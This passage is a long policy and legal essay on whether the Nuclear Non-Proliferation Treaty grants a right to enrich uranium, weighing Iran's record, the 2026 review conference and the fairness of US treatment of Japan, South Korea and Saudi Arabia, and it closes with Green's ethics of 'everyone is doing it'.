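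Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over their obligations under other agreements. Joyner argues that the article does not apply to enrichment because enrichment is a right, not an obligation. A reader of his post objected by citing the Lockerbie case, in which Libya claimed a right under an aviation treaty to try two bombing suspects itself, while the Security Council had ordered it to hand them over. In a 1992 interim ruling, the ICJ refused to protect Libya's claimed right because, on a preliminary view, the Council's order prevailed. The Court never gave a final ruling, but the interim one weighs against Joyner's distinction between rights and obligations.

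### The claim that there is no right to make fuel

Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, take the opposite view. They point out that the treaty's text doesn't mention a right to make fuel, and that some countries tried and failed to add a right to the "entire fuel cycle" during the negotiations. Diplomats from Britain, Sweden and a few developing countries argued that the treaty should not allow fuel-making at all, because it was the kind of activity the treaty was meant to prevent. They were told the issue would be dealt with later, but it never was.

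In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, by experts from the US atomic bomb project, concluded that inspectors could never reliably keep enrichment and plutonium separation from being used for weapons. Inspectors might detect a diversion, but not early enough for anyone to prevent a bomb. Sokolski and Squassoni also argue that this is still true and that a state with a fuel plant can break out within weeks or months. If so, calling a plant peaceful and inspecting it does not make it safe. They regard US acceptance of plants in Japan and Europe as a series of mistakes that later governments need not repeat.

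The US government adopted part of this position in 2026. Sokolski reports in *Can the NPT keep nuclear weapons from spreading?* that the US representative, Christopher Yeaw, told the review conference in May that there is no "inalienable right" to enrich uranium. This was a change from the George W. Bush and Obama administrations, whose senior officials had publicly conceded that Iran had this right, as Sokolski and Squassoni acknowledge.

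However, the lack of a right to enrich does not mean that enrichment is banned. The failed amendments show that the parties refused to guarantee the fuel cycle, but the objections from Britain and Sweden also failed to produce a prohibition, so the negotiating history counts equally against reading one into the treaty. The practice of other states carries most weight on this question of whether enrichment is banned. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have enriched under safeguards for decades, and the other parties have not treated their plants as the manufacture of weapons under Article II. Sokolski himself writes that "henceforth" the treaty needs to be interpreted to forbid fuel-making by states without weapons, which reads more like a proposal for a new rule than a description of the existing one.

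### Permission on condition of safeguards

Goodman (2026) takes a position between these two in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*. Goodman, who retired from the US State Department after 30 years of work on nuclear policy, argues that the NPT establishes no explicit right to any particular technology but generally permits enrichment and reprocessing if a state does not use them for weapons and accepts safeguards.

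Goodman's evidence comes from the treaty negotiations. American negotiators told other governments that the treaty would not prohibit enriching uranium or stockpiling the product if both were under IAEA safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union chaired the negotiations together, drafted the text and decided how to answer proposed amendments, so Goodman considers the American statements authoritative. The Johnson administration repeated the assurance to the US Senate in 1968. William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, also told senators that making a component useful only in a nuclear explosive would count as "manufacture". On Foster's account, a state could break Article II long before it had a complete bomb, but an inspected fuel plant would not in itself be a breach.

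Goodman finds no duty to supply the technology either. The United States made clear at the time that the treaty's promise of the "fullest possible exchange" would not override export controls or compel anyone to sell. In support, Wulf notes that by 1978 the United States, Canada and Australia were requiring buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules, adopted the same requirement in 1992. The other parties knew of these conditions when they extended the treaty in 1995.

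This evidence is good but not conclusive, because many of the parties do object. Speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement in May 2026, Indonesia called restrictions on transfers to states with full safeguards inconsistent with the "letter and spirit" of the treaty, according to UN Transcripts' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference* (2026). Saudi Arabia called extra restrictions on compliant states a violation. A practice that so many parties condemn is hard to read as an agreement among them. But the suppliers don't need an agreement if the treaty never obliged them to sell, because they then remain free to refuse under the same *Lotus* principle on which Joyner relies.

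The treaty does not specify what happens when a state fails to meet the condition, which is a serious difficulty for Goodman's reading. He describes a presumption that safeguarded activities are peaceful, which a state loses if it diverts material or works in secret. The treaty contains no such presumption, no procedure for withdrawing it and no rule for when it is restored. In practice the decision falls to the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, and to the Security Council, where five states have a veto. Sokolski and Squassoni would add that the condition is worth little if inspectors cannot give timely warning.

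Even so, Goodman's account fits the evidence best. It explains why nobody treats the Dutch plant as a violation and why suppliers may still refuse to build another one elsewhere. It also gives the argument from adoption little support, because each state's permission depends on its own conduct, not on how many other states have met the condition.

### Iran's record

In 2003 the IAEA confirmed allegations that Iran had undeclared nuclear activities. Iran's defenders reply that the rules then in force did not require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. That is a fair defence of the unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz, but not of Iran's failure to report uranium it had imported from China. In September 2005 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The United States also concluded that the hidden programme had been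 meant to produce weapons, which would violate Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Security Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions that December, but Iran kept enriching. The demand made Iran's legal position different from Japan's or Brazil's, however one interprets Article IV, unless Joyner is right that the demand was void.

The Security Council endorsed the 2015 deal and ended its earlier resolutions, and Iran could then lawfully enrich uranium to 3.67%. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran began to exceed the agreed limits, and in 2021 it started enriching to 60%. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms at that level, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

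Iran's UN mission is correct that the NPT sets no maximum level of uranium enrichment. But Article IV protects only peaceful purposes, and the level of Iran's enrichment, 60%, and the amount it stockpiled are evidence of its purpose. Iran had cited medical isotopes, but it used only a tiny part of the stockpile for them. In *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (Yeaw, 2026), the American delegate said that Iran had "no credible, conceivable civilian justification" for the stockpile, and the European Union agreed that it had no credible one. These judgements make a weapons aim more plausible but do not prove that Iran had begun to manufacture a weapon. Yeaw's formal charge was narrower. He said that Iran had violated Article III, based on two separate IAEA findings of non-compliance.

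The second of those findings came on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran the next day, when inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared Iranian site, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities later that month. By May 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany invoked a procedure in the 2015 settlement to restore the old Security Council resolutions from late September. The EU holds that the resolutions again oblige Iran to suspend sensitive activities, while Iran, Russia and China reject the procedure as invalid.

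Iran calls the attacks unlawful, and China told the review conference that unauthorised strikes on safeguarded facilities seriously violate international law. Whether the attacks were lawful is a separate question from whether Iran complied with its own obligations. A safeguards violation does not by itself entitle another state to bomb, and a later illegal attack does not undo the violation.

Talks resumed in February 2026. Iran had said that it was no longer enriching, but Araghchi insisted that "zero enrichment can never be accepted by us", according to Reuters' *Iran insists on right to enrichment, ready for confidence-building*. A diplomat told Reuters that Tehran was willing to discuss the level and purity of enrichment if it could continue on Iranian soil. Washington wanted a complete halt. KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026) reported that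 negotiators left Geneva on 26 February without a deal. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

A ceasefire followed on 8 April. On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum giving them 60 days to reach a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they missed the 17 August deadline, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). In mid-November Iran's foreign ministry ruled out suspending or reducing enrichment to get a deal, and denied holding recent nuclear talks (Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026)). The other obstacle is the stockpile of enriched uranium, which Iran would not send abroad under any agreement, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In early December Araghchi said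 diplomacy was still open, but wanted Washington first to either meet seven Iranian demands or take steps to build confidence.

### Does a breach forfeit what others keep?

Iran's supporters argue that Article IV of the NPT covers "all the Parties" and has no exception for states accused of violations. One commenter on Joyner's post suggested that the six powers then negotiating with Iran, which included Russia and China, wanted to add the words "except for the Islamic Republic". The supporters are right about the text, since no article of the treaty removes the right to peaceful nuclear energy as a punishment.

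Joyner also denies that violating a safeguards agreement violates the NPT itself. Wulf replies convincingly that Article III requires safeguards on all nuclear material, so a state that hides some of its material breaks Article III as well as its agreement with the IAEA.

The consequences come mostly from outside the NPT. The IAEA's statute lets the agency suspend a member's privileges, and the Security Council can restrict a nuclear programme under its Charter power to maintain peace. Both powers are older than the NPT, and Goodman argues that the treaty did not reduce them. If one party commits a material breach, the general law of treaties also lets the others suspend the NPT towards it by unanimous agreement, which 190 governments are unlikely to reach.

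A breach therefore gives others grounds to suspend or restrict what a state may do, but someone with authority has to decide to do so, and the loss need not be permanent. In 1992 the IAEA's board found that Romania had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium under the Ceaușescu dictatorship. The new government had asked for the inspection, and Romania went on running reactors as a normal member of the treaty. Under the 2015 deal, other states would similarly treat Iran's programme like that of any other party without nuclear weapons once Iran had carried out the deal.

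This answers most of the complaint about discrimination. Japan may enrich uranium while a Security Council order forbids Iran to, because Japan has no comparable record of violations. Treating states differently because their records differ is not discrimination in the sense of Article IV. The charge that the authorities punish one state's violation and overlook another's is separate and concerns fairness.

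### Chemical and biological weapons

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons cover capabilities far more common than enrichment. Phosgene was among the deadliest gases of the First World War, and chemical companies now use it to make plastics. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines has much of the equipment needed to grow them as weapons. Nearly every industrial country has such plants, so banning the capability would have shut down much of the chemical and pharmaceutical industries. The treaties instead make legality depend on purpose, and on whether the types and quantities of material fit that purpose.

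| Treaty | In force since | When dual-use material is lawful | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, for states without nuclear weapons | 1970 | When it is under safeguards and in peaceful use, with no stated limit on type or quantity | IAEA |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | When the types and quantities have a protective, preventive medical or other peaceful justification | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | When it is for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |

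Under this test, a tank of phosgene is lawful at a plastics factory but is a chemical weapon at a plant that fills artillery shells, even if every other country has one too. Widespread adoption explains why the treaties permit the technology, but it cannot justify any particular stock.

Iran's critics would have a simpler case if the NPT contained the same test, because Iran would have had to name a peaceful use that required 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the level in ordinary reactor fuel. Under the treaty as written, critics must rely on the general phrase "peaceful purposes", and Iran can answer that no article contains an enrichment percentage.

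A purpose test works only if there is a way to check a state's purpose. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was one of the three states that kept the treaty's official copies. With no inspectors, other governments could not establish what its laboratories were for. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger because it adds inspections and a fixed limit. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as nerve agents, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. If a state exceeds that limit, inspectors do not have to establish its intentions.

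### How the 2026 review conference ended

The parties to the NPT could have clarified Article IV at their review conference in New York, which ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026. They agreed on the general right to peaceful nuclear energy, which the European Union (2026) and China's delegate, Shen (2026), both reaffirmed. They were as divided as before on enrichment. Russia and Iran asserted a right to enrich, and the United States and Britain denied it. The Arab Group opposed additional restrictions on peaceful programmes but also called on Iran to cooperate fully with the IAEA.

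The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Early drafts contained extensive passages on Iran's safeguards violations and on the attacks against its facilities. By the last draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), these had shrunk to one bracketed paragraph, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats cited in Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping language critical of Iran. Iran rejected the reference to itself and objected that the condemnation of the attacks had been removed. Seeing no consensus, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward.

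Adopting that sentence would not have settled the dispute over enrichment, because the sentence concerned weapons, which Article II already forbids Iran to acquire. The legal force of conference documents is also disputed. Wulf regards them as political commitments, partly because many governments cannot make treaty law without their legislatures, whereas Joyner thinks they can show how the parties agree to read the treaty. The parties reached no agreement in 2026, and the next review conference is not until 2031.

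## Whether fairness requires letting newcomers have what others have

A rule can be lawful and still be unfair. South Korea agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel without American consent, so it has no legal complaint when the United States withholds that consent. But Japan, another US ally without nuclear weapons, is allowed to do both, and many South Koreans want to know why their country is treated differently.

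The newcomers' argument rests on the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. If two states run similar reactors, accept the same inspections and have kept the same promises, anyone who lets one enrich uranium but refuses the other owes the second a reason. This argument needs only one comparable state that already has the capability, whereas arguments from harmlessness or custom depend on how many states have it and what they have done with it.

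### The charge of a double standard

Newcomers have a further grievance when the states refusing them hold the capability themselves. The early adopters gained the fuel, the expertise and the export business, and now warn others of dangers they accepted themselves. Chew argues in a commentary for RSIS that, since Japan and several other states without nuclear weapons already have latent capability, it "would not be justifiable" to deny newcomers uranium enrichment that would make their energy supply more resilient. He also opposes confining fuel-making to the five recognised nuclear powers, because that would widen the gap in status between them and everyone else and deepen the world's dependence on Russia, which has over 40% of enrichment capacity.

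Iranian officials have long complained about Israel, which never joined the NPT, is almost certainly nuclear-armed and keeps inspectors out of its main reactor site. In 2025 Israel bombed Iranian plants that were under safeguards. The US agreement with Saudi Arabia, signed on 22 July 2026, added a second comparison. Washington had been demanding that Iran stop enriching altogether, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the Saudi deal offers a path to enrichment of up to 20% and does not require the wider inspections of the additional protocol. Washington has demanded such inspections of Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *A pact, then a spanner*.

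A day after the signing, President Trump said the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and so normalising relations with Israel, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says Saudi nuclear pact requires kingdom to normalize Israel relations* (2026) reported. He also said it allowed no enrichment. The text sent to Congress does not contain the condition about Israel, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. The episode still illustrates the complaint that access depends on alliances, because recognising Israel, though it may be a good thing for Saudi Arabia to do, would not make a centrifuge plant any safer.

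Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist who opposes Saudi enrichment, disputes that the United States has generally favoured its friends. In Gordon, Kroenig and colleagues' *Experts react*, a collection of comments from the Atlantic Council, he writes that Washington restricted fuel-making for "friends and enemies alike", citing South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. He is right about those three, but Washington gave Japan its consent, and in 2008 it signed a nuclear agreement with India, which had tested bombs outside the NPT. Washington generally refused, but made exceptions for a few partners.

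In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why Seoul may not get the Saudi nuclear exception*, Thomas Countryman, who led the American side in talks with Seoul from 2013 to 2015, worries that the Saudi agreement "opens the door for other countries to do the same thing with their friends". If Russia later offered an enrichment plant to one of its friends, the United States would find it hard to object on principle.

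### "Nuclear apartheid"

The most famous name for this complaint comes from the negotiations that produced the NPT. As Hamidi (2019) recounts in *Law as discursive resource*, the Indian delegate V.C. Trivedi said that civil nuclear powers could tolerate an apartheid in weapons, but not "an atomic apartheid in their economic and peaceful development". The word tied nuclear policy to racial discrimination in South Africa, which the newly independent states all condemned. It also suited a treaty that would reserve the status of nuclear-weapon state for those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967.

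Trivedi was asking for civil nuclear technology, such as reactors, and was prepared to put up with the weapons monopoly. But after India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, used the phrase to defend the tests, in an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

Hamidi accepts that the inequality is real but thinks governments use the phrase "nuclear apartheid" to gain status. Pakistan and India both wanted recognition as nuclear-weapon states, and neither was asking for an end to the division between those states and the rest. Pakistan has cited nuclear apartheid as its reason for staying outside the NPT. India sought recognition from the United States and settled for being called "responsible".

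This is good evidence about the motives of India and Pakistan, but it doesn't refute the complaint. A state that objects to the rules only because it wants to join the upper class may still be right about the rules. Hamidi's argument is stronger against the remedy. Admitting India to the upper class would leave every other state in the lower one, so a government that asks only to move up itself can't claim to be ending the inequality.

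The analogy with apartheid is also weak because apartheid denied rights to people, whereas a nuclear plant belongs to a state and its risks fall partly on people in other states. A neighbour within missile range has as good a claim to fair treatment as the government that wants the plant.

### Which differences a neutral judge could accept

Unequal treatment is fair if a relevant difference explains it. We can test a proposed difference by imagining a judge who reads each state's nuclear file with the name removed and must apply the same standard to all of them.

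The judge could use a state's compliance record, since a government controls whether it declares its plants. Compliance record is the main difference between Iran and Japan. The standard would have to apply to friends as well, and let a state recover its standing after a period of good conduct.

Inspection is an even easier standard to defend, because any government can meet it by signing an agreement. It would also bind existing holders. Anyone who required Saudi Arabia to accept the additional protocol would have to require the same of Argentina and Brazil, or explain why their joint inspection agency was an adequate substitute.

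Civil need is relevant but harder to measure. Iran's 60% enriched uranium fails this test, and Massoud (2026), in *Gulf and European states raise concern over Iran's nuclear programme*, reported that both Gulf and European governments saw no civilian need for it. The test is less clear for low-enriched fuel. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023 but still enriches uranium for export, so it would fail if only domestic reactors counted. But if exports counted too, any newcomer could claim a civil need by saying that it planned to export.

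Judging a state by its region raises a separate problem, because no state can change where it is. A judge could take a dangerous region into account, but only by treating every state in it the same way. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, made roughly this point about the Saudi deal in WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. He saw no sense in stopping one Middle Eastern country from getting a weapon while encouraging another. His colleague John Cornyn called the comparison "a false equivalency" because, he said, Iran is determined to build a bomb. That difference matters if it is real, but Saudi Arabia's intentions are also in question. Its crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would acquire nuclear weapons if Iran did, and a US intelligence assessment of September 2026 concluded that the kingdom had not ruled them out, according to the Cato Institute's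 *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

The date a state adopted the technology is a much weaker reason for treating it differently. Legislators often exempt existing buildings from a new safety code because the owners built in good faith and rebuilding is expensive. Those reasons can justify giving existing holders time to adapt, but not a permanent privilege, particularly if they want to build new plants.

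The judge would not consider a state's friendship with a supplier, but might consider some facts that come with it, such as a security guarantee or an ally's close monitoring of the programme. If those are the reasons, the rule should mention guarantees and monitoring, and a state that obtained them from someone other than Washington should benefit too.

A supplier might answer that it owns the technology, owes it to nobody and may sell to whom it likes. This is a reasonable reply from a seller, and the NPT probably allows it. It is less convincing from a government that also decides which other states may build their own plants and enforces its decisions with sanctions and air strikes, because people expect more impartiality from those who enforce rules than from those who sell goods.

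### How Japan got permission

Japan once made the newcomer's argument. Under a 1968 agreement, it needed American consent to reprocess fuel of US origin. In 1977 it was about to open a reprocessing plant at Tokai when President Jimmy Carter halted commercial reprocessing in the United States and pressed other countries to stop. Japanese negotiators argued that a country with little oil, gas or uranium needed plutonium as fuel. They also complained that the United States was treating Japan worse than West Germany, which did not need the same consent.

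Carter gave way that September and let Tokai process up to 99 tonnes of spent fuel over two years. Extensions kept the plant running. A new agreement took effect in 1988 and gave Japan advance consent to reprocessing for 30 years. It has remained in force since 2018, and either side can end it with six months' notice. It also lets Japan enrich uranium to below 20% without asking each time.

The civil case for Japan's plutonium has weakened. Japan meant to use it in fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, but in 2016 the government decided to scrap Monju, its troubled prototype. Ordinary reactors can burn some plutonium in mixed fuel, though much less than planned. Work on a larger reprocessing plant at Rokkasho began in 1993, and its owner has postponed the opening more than 25 times. At the end of 2024, Japan owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium,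 enough for around 5,500 bombs at 8 kilograms each. Most of it was stored in Britain and France.

Japan has more plutonium than its reactors can soon use. It has an excellent inspection record and promised in 2018 not to let the stock grow. But someone who compared Japan's civil need with South Korea's might well conclude that Japan should reprocess less, even if they didn't suspect it of wanting bombs. Reprocessing less would remove the inequality without giving South Korea anything.

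### What South Korea is asking for

South Korea has a better civil case for enrichment than most of the states that already enrich. It runs 26 reactors, and with its export projects it needs fuel for about 40, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Carlson reported an industry view that an enrichment plant becomes economical at half that number. The country has applied the additional protocol since 2004, and every year since 2007 the IAEA has concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. President Lee Jae Myung rejects calls for a South Korean bomb.

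The Korea Times goes too far in claiming that Seoul has consistently complied with safeguards. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny quantity of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%, without telling the IAEA. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not find the country non-compliant. In the 1970s the military government of Park Chung-hee ran a secret nuclear weapons programme and tried to buy a French reprocessing plant. It dropped the purchase in 1976 under American pressure, a year before Carter gave way over Tokai. In 1992 South Korea agreed with North Korea that neither would have enrichment or reprocessing facilities, a promise the North has flagrantly broken.

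These facts explain why Washington once treated the two allies differently, but they are a weaker reason to do so today. Anyone who thinks that states can recover from old violations, as Romania did, would not hold experiments from 2000 and earlier against a country with almost two decades of clean inspections. South Korean politicians' open interest in a weapons option is a more serious objection, because it bears on what a plant would be used for today.

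South Korean commentators also cite Saudi Arabia, but South Korea wants to control its own plant, and equal treatment with Saudi Arabia would entitle it at most to an American-run plant on Korean soil. If the two-year study favours enrichment, an American company would build and run the Saudi plant. If it doesn't, Saudi Arabia would be barred from enriching on its own or with another partner for ten years.

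South Korea and the United States have made little progress. Their joint fact sheet of November 2025 included a commitment to expand South Korea's rights to enrich and reprocess. Talks on revising the nuclear agreement opened in June 2026, but a second round planned for July did not take place, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). In late October an American official saw "opportunities for collaboration" on enrichment and reprocessing but said that many issues remained, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The same newspaper's *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says* reported that on 4 December Kang Kyung-wha, the South Korean ambassador in Washington, said she expected the stalled talks to resume soon. She hoped a meeting between Lee and Trump at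 the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December would add momentum. A Korean official quoted in the same article expects more resistance next year, when the Democrats will control both chambers of Congress.

The Saudi agreement is further along, and will take effect after 14 December unless both chambers vote to stop it. The former diplomat Jun Bong-geun argued in The Korea Times' *US-Saudi nuclear deal offers opportunities, challenges for Korea's own enrichment bid* (2026) that the difference arose because Saudi Arabia could credibly threaten to turn to China or Russia, while South Korea is "a captive ally" with nowhere else to go. If he is right, Seoul is worse off because it is loyal, which no neutral judge could accept as a reason for the difference.

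| State | Additional protocol in force | Compliance record | Power reactors | US position on fuel-making, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | No finding of non-compliance | 33 | Consent given in advance |
| South Korea | Yes | Undeclared experiments, disclosed in 2004; no finding of non-compliance | 26 | Consent required; talks stalled |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No finding of non-compliance, but little activity to inspect | 0 | Possible American-run plant after a two-year study |
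| Iran | No | Findings of non-compliance in 2005 and 2025 | 1 | Publicly opposed |

The last entry in the table may be changing. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relayed a Saudi channel's report in November that Washington would accept enrichment to 3.67%, but Iran denied holding recent nuclear talks. Given the facts in the table, it is hard to see how an impartial rule could put Saudi Arabia ahead of South Korea. South Korea therefore has a good complaint against the United States, although that alone doesn't show that it should have its own plant.

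### Equality in either direction

The principle that like cases deserve like treatment doesn't favour giving newcomers a capability over denying it to everyone. A school that lets one pupil carry a penknife but not another can end the unfairness by allowing both knives or neither. Equal treatment in nuclear policy can likewise mean extending the capability to every state that meets the conditions, or restricting it so that no state holds it nationally.

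Philosophers often object to "levelling down", or making people equal by taking something away from those who have it. Blinding the sighted would make them equal to the blind but help nobody. The objection has less force here because each state gains some safety when its neighbours give up their plants. But restriction still has drawbacks, since a state without its own plant has to trust someone else to supply its fuel.

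Letting one newcomer have the capability also tends to lead others to seek it. The 2009 agreement in which the UAE gave up making nuclear fuel lets it ask for changes if another state in the Middle East gets better terms. The Jerusalem Post's *US-Saudi nuclear deal*, an opinion article, predicts that Iran and the UAE will both want what Saudi Arabia is getting. Chew himself expects trouble as more states make fuel for small reactors. Some of these reactors will use uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, and stocks of it would shorten breakout times. He proposes assessing each state's intentions, which is sensible but means that Japan's latency alone can't justify a newcomer's.

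Iran wants to restrict nuclear weapons but extend access to enrichment. In June 2026 it asked the Gulf states to support a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, according to The News International's *Iran seeks GCC backing for 'nuclear-weapon-free zone' in Middle East* (2026). Such a zone would require Israel to give up its bombs but let Iran keep its centrifuges. If the same restriction applied to enrichment, no state in the region would have its own enrichment plant.

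In 2003, ElBaradei proposed putting all enrichment and reprocessing worldwide under multinational control. In February 2004, President George W. Bush instead asked suppliers to refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. In return, states that gave up these technologies would have reliable access to fuel at a reasonable price.

Many governments without nuclear weapons distrusted Bush's offer. It divided them by when they had built a plant, so Japan would keep a privilege that South Korea could never earn. It also asked them to rely on fuel from suppliers that might one day cut them off for political reasons. Some reacted by trying to qualify before the cut-off, and in the years that followed, Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa all showed new interest in enrichment. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted conditions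 based mostly on conduct, such as NPT membership, compliance with safeguards and the additional protocol, with an allowance for regional inspection systems like that of Argentina and Brazil. A neutral judge could defend these conditions much more easily than Bush's cut-off.

Fuel banks address states' fear of being cut off from reactor fuel. The IAEA has one in Kazakhstan, which received its uranium in 2019. A state in good standing on safeguards can buy from it if its supply fails for political reasons and it can't find another seller, and it doesn't have to renounce making its own fuel. The bank is useful insurance for a country with one or two reactors. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and a large reactor uses a little over 20 tonnes a year, so it could supply one reactor for about four years but a fleet the size of South Korea's for only about two months.

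A jointly owned plant could supply far more. In spring 2025, negotiators discussed a consortium in which Iran, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and perhaps others would share one enrichment programme. Each partner would get fuel and could watch the others. The negotiators could not agree where to put the plant. Iran was open to a consortium on its own soil, in addition to its national programme, while the United States wanted enrichment in Iran to end. Israel's attack that June ended the talks.

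Iran has some reason to be wary of foreign partners. Under the Shah it bought a stake in Eurodif, a French-based enrichment consortium, but never received any enriched uranium. A consortium in the Gulf would need guarantees strong enough to survive a revolution or a change of president. Putting the plant in Iran would reassure Iran but worry other countries, because its government could expel the foreign staff and keep the centrifuges.

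A consortium would still answer most of the fairness complaint if all the partners had the same rights and none kept a separate plant. Iran could object that three of the five states newcomers cite as precedents, Japan, Brazil and Argentina, still had national programmes. The other two, Germany and the Netherlands, enrich uranium through URENCO, a company they set up jointly with Britain, so they are precedents for sharing a plant.

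## When "everyone is doing it" makes a harmful act permissible

A government could concede that the world would be safer if fewer states enriched uranium, and still see no point in holding back alone. It would then be arguing that a harmful practice becomes permissible for one more participant once enough others take part, which is different from arguing that enrichment is harmless, lawful or owed to it in fairness. People defend padding expense claims and not paying taxes in the same way.

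### Green's five conditions

In *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991), Ronald Green, an ethicist at Dartmouth College, works out when this defence succeeds. He is interested in people who admit that a behaviour is undesirable but think its prevalence justifies them anyway. He separates this defence from other things people mean by the same words. Some mean that the behaviour must be harmless because so many people do it. Some are pointing to a convention, like a motorist who drives on the left because everyone else in the country does. Others object to selective punishment, like a speeding driver who admits the offence but asks why the police stopped only him.

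He means a justification, not an excuse. We excuse people when they have done something impermissible but we withhold the blame they deserve, for example because they didn't know what they were doing. People whose act is justified deserve no blame in the first place. A government that defends its enrichment plant in this way is therefore claiming more than mitigating circumstances.

Green proposes five conditions, which in plain words are:

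1. Abstaining would cause the actor a serious loss that it cannot reasonably avoid.
2. Joining in would not cause others significantly more harm.
3. Joining in would not lead others to behave as badly or worse.
4. Abstaining would not lead others to abstain.
5. Abstaining would lead others to do the same thing in a more harmful way.

An actor that meets the first four conditions may join in but doesn't have to. When those conditions hold, joining in does others little harm and spares the actor a loss, and people are usually free to accept a loss for the sake of a principle. The fifth condition can create a duty to join in, because an actor that abstains when it holds leaves other people worse off.

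Green calls the fifth the "Judenrat condition", after the councils of Jewish leaders in German-occupied areas during the Holocaust. Their members often argued that they had to cooperate in German crimes, because otherwise the Germans would take direct control and make Jews suffer even more. Green considers the moral logic valid but adds that the argument usually proved tragically wrong on the facts. Anyone who relies on this condition is predicting what others will do, and may be wrong.

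Green allows that the loss in the first condition can also create a duty if it would fall on people the actor is responsible for. This matters for governments because a state's losses fall mostly on its citizens. An individual may choose to suffer for a principle, but a minister who lets the power stations run out of fuel is choosing for millions of others. But the conditions about harm to foreigners still apply when a government has a duty to its citizens.

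The loss must also be unavoidable, which Green says requires a reasonable and impartial comparison of the alternatives. He credits part of this idea to Thomas Hobbes, who thought people need not obey moral rules that nobody else obeys if obeying them would bring about their own "certain ruin". Hobbes did not exempt people who had enough assurance that others would keep the rules towards them.

Green judges an actor's influence on others by what would happen if everyone knew that people in its position allow themselves to act as it does, even if the actor could keep its own conduct secret. Under this publicity test, a tax evader can't argue that nobody will follow his example because nobody will find out. Likewise, a state with a hidden enrichment plant can't claim that it sets no example.

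Green applies the conditions to business cases, including one in which a firm faces demands for payments in a foreign country. The firm may pay if it would lose its business there by refusing, the payment would do little further harm, and nobody else would change their behaviour whatever the firm did. It may also refuse, and Green gives practical reasons for doing so: refusing could protect the firm from later extortion, and paying could damage its standing at home. Griffiths and Crisp, who analysed four attempted bribes, also conclude that a business leader might be right to pay.

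A firm that is permitted to pay could still have a duty to seek reform, for instance by reporting the demands or persuading its competitors to refuse together. The permission depends on a bad situation that the firm can't change by itself. If the firm could help change that situation without unreasonable sacrifice and doesn't try, the loss it would suffer by refusing to pay begins to look avoidable.

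### De George's objection

In *Green and Everybody's Doing It*, Richard De George (1991) is unconvinced that "everybody's doing it" justifies an otherwise immoral act, and he points out that people don't usually accept it as a justification. Children try it on their parents without success, and business people try it when they pay bribes abroad. Abraham asked God to spare Sodom and Gomorrah if ten just men could be found there, but he did not argue that anyone was just because he did what everyone else did.

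These examples are effective against the bare claim that popularity makes an act right, but less so against Green's conditions, which most of the people in them would fail to meet. A child who has to go to bed before her friends suffers no serious loss, and the men of Sodom were doing others a great deal of harm. In Green's account, prevalence matters morally only because it can change what a person loses by abstaining and what abstaining achieves.

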